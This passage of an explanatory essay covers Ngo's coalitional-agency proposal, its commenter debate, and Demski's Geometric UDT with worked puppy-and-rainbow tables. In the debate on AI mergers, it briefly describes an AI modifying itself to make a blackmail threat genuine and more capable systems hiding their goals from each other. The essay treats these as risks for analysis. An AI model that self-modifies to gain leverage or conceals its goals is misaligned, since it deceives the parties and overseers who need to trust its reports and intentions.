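- To settle on goals, they vote by random ballot, which selects each voter's favourite option with a probability equal to the voter's share of the votes.

Random ballots are Thompson sampling with voters in place of hypotheses, so they maximize a weighted product of the voters' chances of getting their favourite option. In a prediction market, traders who follow the Kelly formula gain influence the way a Bayesian's hypotheses gain probability. These parallels connect Ngo's proposal to Garrabrant's, but Ngo didn't derive the procedures from maximizing a product. Ngo conjectured that expected utility maximizers who bargained over procedures would often choose something like them, and described the work as vague and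 tentative.

A commenter raised the weighted-sum objection against the proposal, arguing that the parties to a merger, whatever else they want, should want their expected utilities to be Pareto-optimal, since otherwise another merger would be better for both. The mergers that achieve this are the ones that produce an expected utility maximizer, perhaps after a coin toss.

Ngo replied with the example of a marriage. If each spouse is responsible for some decisions, and they can't always talk first, their choices will sometimes conflict, which isn't Pareto-optimal. It would be more efficient for one spouse to make all the decisions while taking the other's interests into account, but few people would agree to this, because the spouse in charge would have little incentive to keep considering the other's interests. Citizens likewise accept some of the inefficiency of democratic competition because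 they don't trust anyone with complete power.

In the example of lean and rich years, slight distrust is enough reason for A to refuse to merge. A expects 3.16 from the single bargain and 3 from bargaining afresh, so A should refuse if there is a 6% chance that the merged agent will ignore A's interests entirely. The Pareto argument is correct about which agreements would be best if everyone kept them, but it doesn't cover how likely the others are to keep them.

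AI systems might be able to solve the problem of trust through secure joint construction, an idea from Tim Freeman that another commenter described. Two AI systems supervise the building of a new one, check that it runs the agreed code, and hand over their resources to it. Ngo answered that this works if the code contains an explicit utility function that they can combine, but not if it is a neural network that nobody can interpret. The scheme could also reward a kind of blackmail, in which an AI claims to get very angry without cake, then modifies itself to make the claim true before the other side inspects it.

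The commenter suggested basing the merger on what each system originally wanted, which the other might infer from records of its training. Ngo doubted this would be easy, because a more intelligent system is better at hiding its own goals as well as at detecting those of others. Someone else thought AI systems could develop ways to reveal their inner workings to each other, provided both sides did so at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union set a rough precedent when they knowingly left some of each other's spies in place, so that the spies could report that no attack was under way if a radar gave a false alarm.

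Easy mergers would also have dangers. If agents with simple, explicit goals can combine quickly, people and other agents may feel pressure to simplify their values before they understand them, so that they aren't left out of the winning coalition. Ngo gave the example of a small council that decides how the world uses advanced AI. A dictatorship could agree to join if its dictator got a seat, but citizens of a democracy might be unwilling to give their current leader so much power. Ngo hoped that coalitional agency could provide the benefits of simple goals without this danger.

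Ngo's 2026 *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* returns to the same conflict and defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans despite hostile behaviour. The benefits of efficiency are easier to measure and come sooner than those of autonomy. In the example, A can calculate the 0.16 lost by not merging, but has no comparable figure for the value of being able to walk away.

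Readers of Ngo's 2025 proposal raised other doubts. One was that an evolved organism's parts live or die together, so natural selection pushes them to cooperate much more than it pushes separate organisms. That would make the single organism a special scale and count against a scale-free theory. One reader worried that a framework built around internal conflict would be a poor guide to designing AI systems with stable goals. Another argued that incentive compatibility can't distinguish coalitions from other groups, because the revelation principle, a standard result in economics, lets us turn any procedure into an honest one by making the participants' strategies part of it. This reader would instead measure how close a group comes to Pareto-optimal results, and treat internal friction as making it less of an agent.

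### Geometric UDT

Abram Demski's Geometric UDT, published in November 2025, uses Nash bargaining but still maximizes expected utility. In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and never changes the probabilities it uses for this comparison. The drawback, according to *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, is that such an agent in some senses doesn't learn. Demski and others had been looking since 2023 for a compromise that allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

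In Demski's example, we are about to build a superintelligent AI and know that humans value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, since puppies are harder to make. The AI will be able to tell which they value within three seconds of being switched on. The obvious policy is to find out and then make what people want, which has an expected utility of 95, so UDT recommends it.

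This changes if the hypotheses about human values are "nosy neighbors", which care about what happens in other possible worlds as well as their own. Suppose that if people value rainbows, they value rainbows in the puppy world just as much as in their own, and likewise for puppies. (One world can contain facts about another, for example if somebody simulates it in detail.) The expected utilities are then:

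| Policy | Each hypothesis cares only about its own world | Each cares equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 45 | 90 |
| What people value in each world | 95 | 95 |
| The opposite in each world | 0 | 95 |

In the last column, UDT recommends making rainbows whatever the AI learns about people. If people value puppies, they get none, even though the AI knows what they want.

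Demski's solution treats the choice of policy as a bargaining problem between the hypotheses. The fallback is the policy of an agent that updates in the ordinary way and so makes what people value. The AI chooses the policy with the largest product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback. Each hypothesis's expected utility is calculated as if that hypothesis were true, and none can be lower than under the fallback. In the table, making more rainbows always means making fewer puppies, so no hypothesis can gain without another losing, and the AI can follow the fallback.

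To see a trade, suppose that rainbows are easier to make in the puppy world, where the AI could produce 200 units' worth of them:

| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Expected utility at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds (UDT) | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| What people value in each world (fallback) | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Geometric UDT | 150 | 112.5 | 131.25 |

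Under Geometric UDT, the AI makes only puppies in the rainbow world, and in the puppy world it uses three quarters of its resources for rainbows and a quarter for puppies. The gains over the fallback are 50 and 22.5, and their product is 1,125.

This policy also maximizes expected utility, but for a different prior. If we divide each hypothesis's equal bargaining power by its gain, as in the earlier formula, and rescale the results to sum to 1, the rainbow hypothesis gets 31% and the puppy hypothesis 69%. Demski calls such a prior "fair", as opposed to the "honest" prior of 50% each. With the fair prior, puppies are clearly better in the rainbow world, but puppies and rainbows are equally good in the puppy world, so the product is still needed to choose a division there, as with the cakes.

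In Geometric UDT, the AI bargains once, over complete policies, and then maximizes expected utility under the fair prior. Demski therefore describes it as VNM-rational, unlike Garrabrant's theory, and considers the connection between the two a bit weak. Garrabrant's rule ranks all lotteries by the product, and no fixed set of weights can reproduce that ranking. But the fair prior in Geometric UDT depends on the fallback and the available policies, so an AI with different options would need a different prior.

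One commenter thought the AI should just make rainbows in Demski's original example. If what is valuable under each hypothesis doesn't depend on which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if people actually cared equally about puppies and rainbows. But if the probabilities express uncertainty about what people want, those who turn out to value only puppies would suffer an avoidable catastrophe. Demski would rather guarantee a good result by people's true values, whatever those are, than maximize an average over guesses about them. The result is only guaranteed to be good compared with the fallback, though, since people who value rainbows would do even better with rainbows everywhere.

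The guarantee also depends on people being nosy. In the trade above, people in the puppy world see most of the universe fill with rainbows, in exchange for puppies in a world that doesn't exist. They benefit only if they care about those puppies as much as the hypothesis assumes. If they don't, they lose out, because they get 22.5 units of puppies instead of the 90 that ordinary value learning would have given them. Demski thinks human values may well be nosy, so it wouldn't be safe to rule such hypotheses out, but wrongly assuming nosiness can also lose value. To reduce that loss, another commenter suggested designing the AI to aim for actions that match the values it observes, rather than for the best result across all worlds.

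Demski pointed out a more technical failure of geometric UDT. Suppose we add the hypothesis that people truly want as many statues as possible, and the opposite hypothesis that they want as few as possible. Any change that improves the outcome under one hypothesis worsens it by the same amount under the other. Neither gain can be positive without violating the other hypothesis's guarantee, so the product of all four gains is zero for every permitted policy. The AI then has no reason to prefer the trade between puppies and rainbows to the fallback, even though the trade need not affect statues.

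If the set of hypotheses is broad enough, every utility function in it has its exact opposite, so any policy that improves on the fallback under one hypothesis does worse than the fallback under another. Demski expects this to be common when machine learning generates the hypotheses, and tentatively suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes actual human values. This would remove the deadlock, but the designers would have to decide which hypotheses to leave out before the AI had learned what people value.
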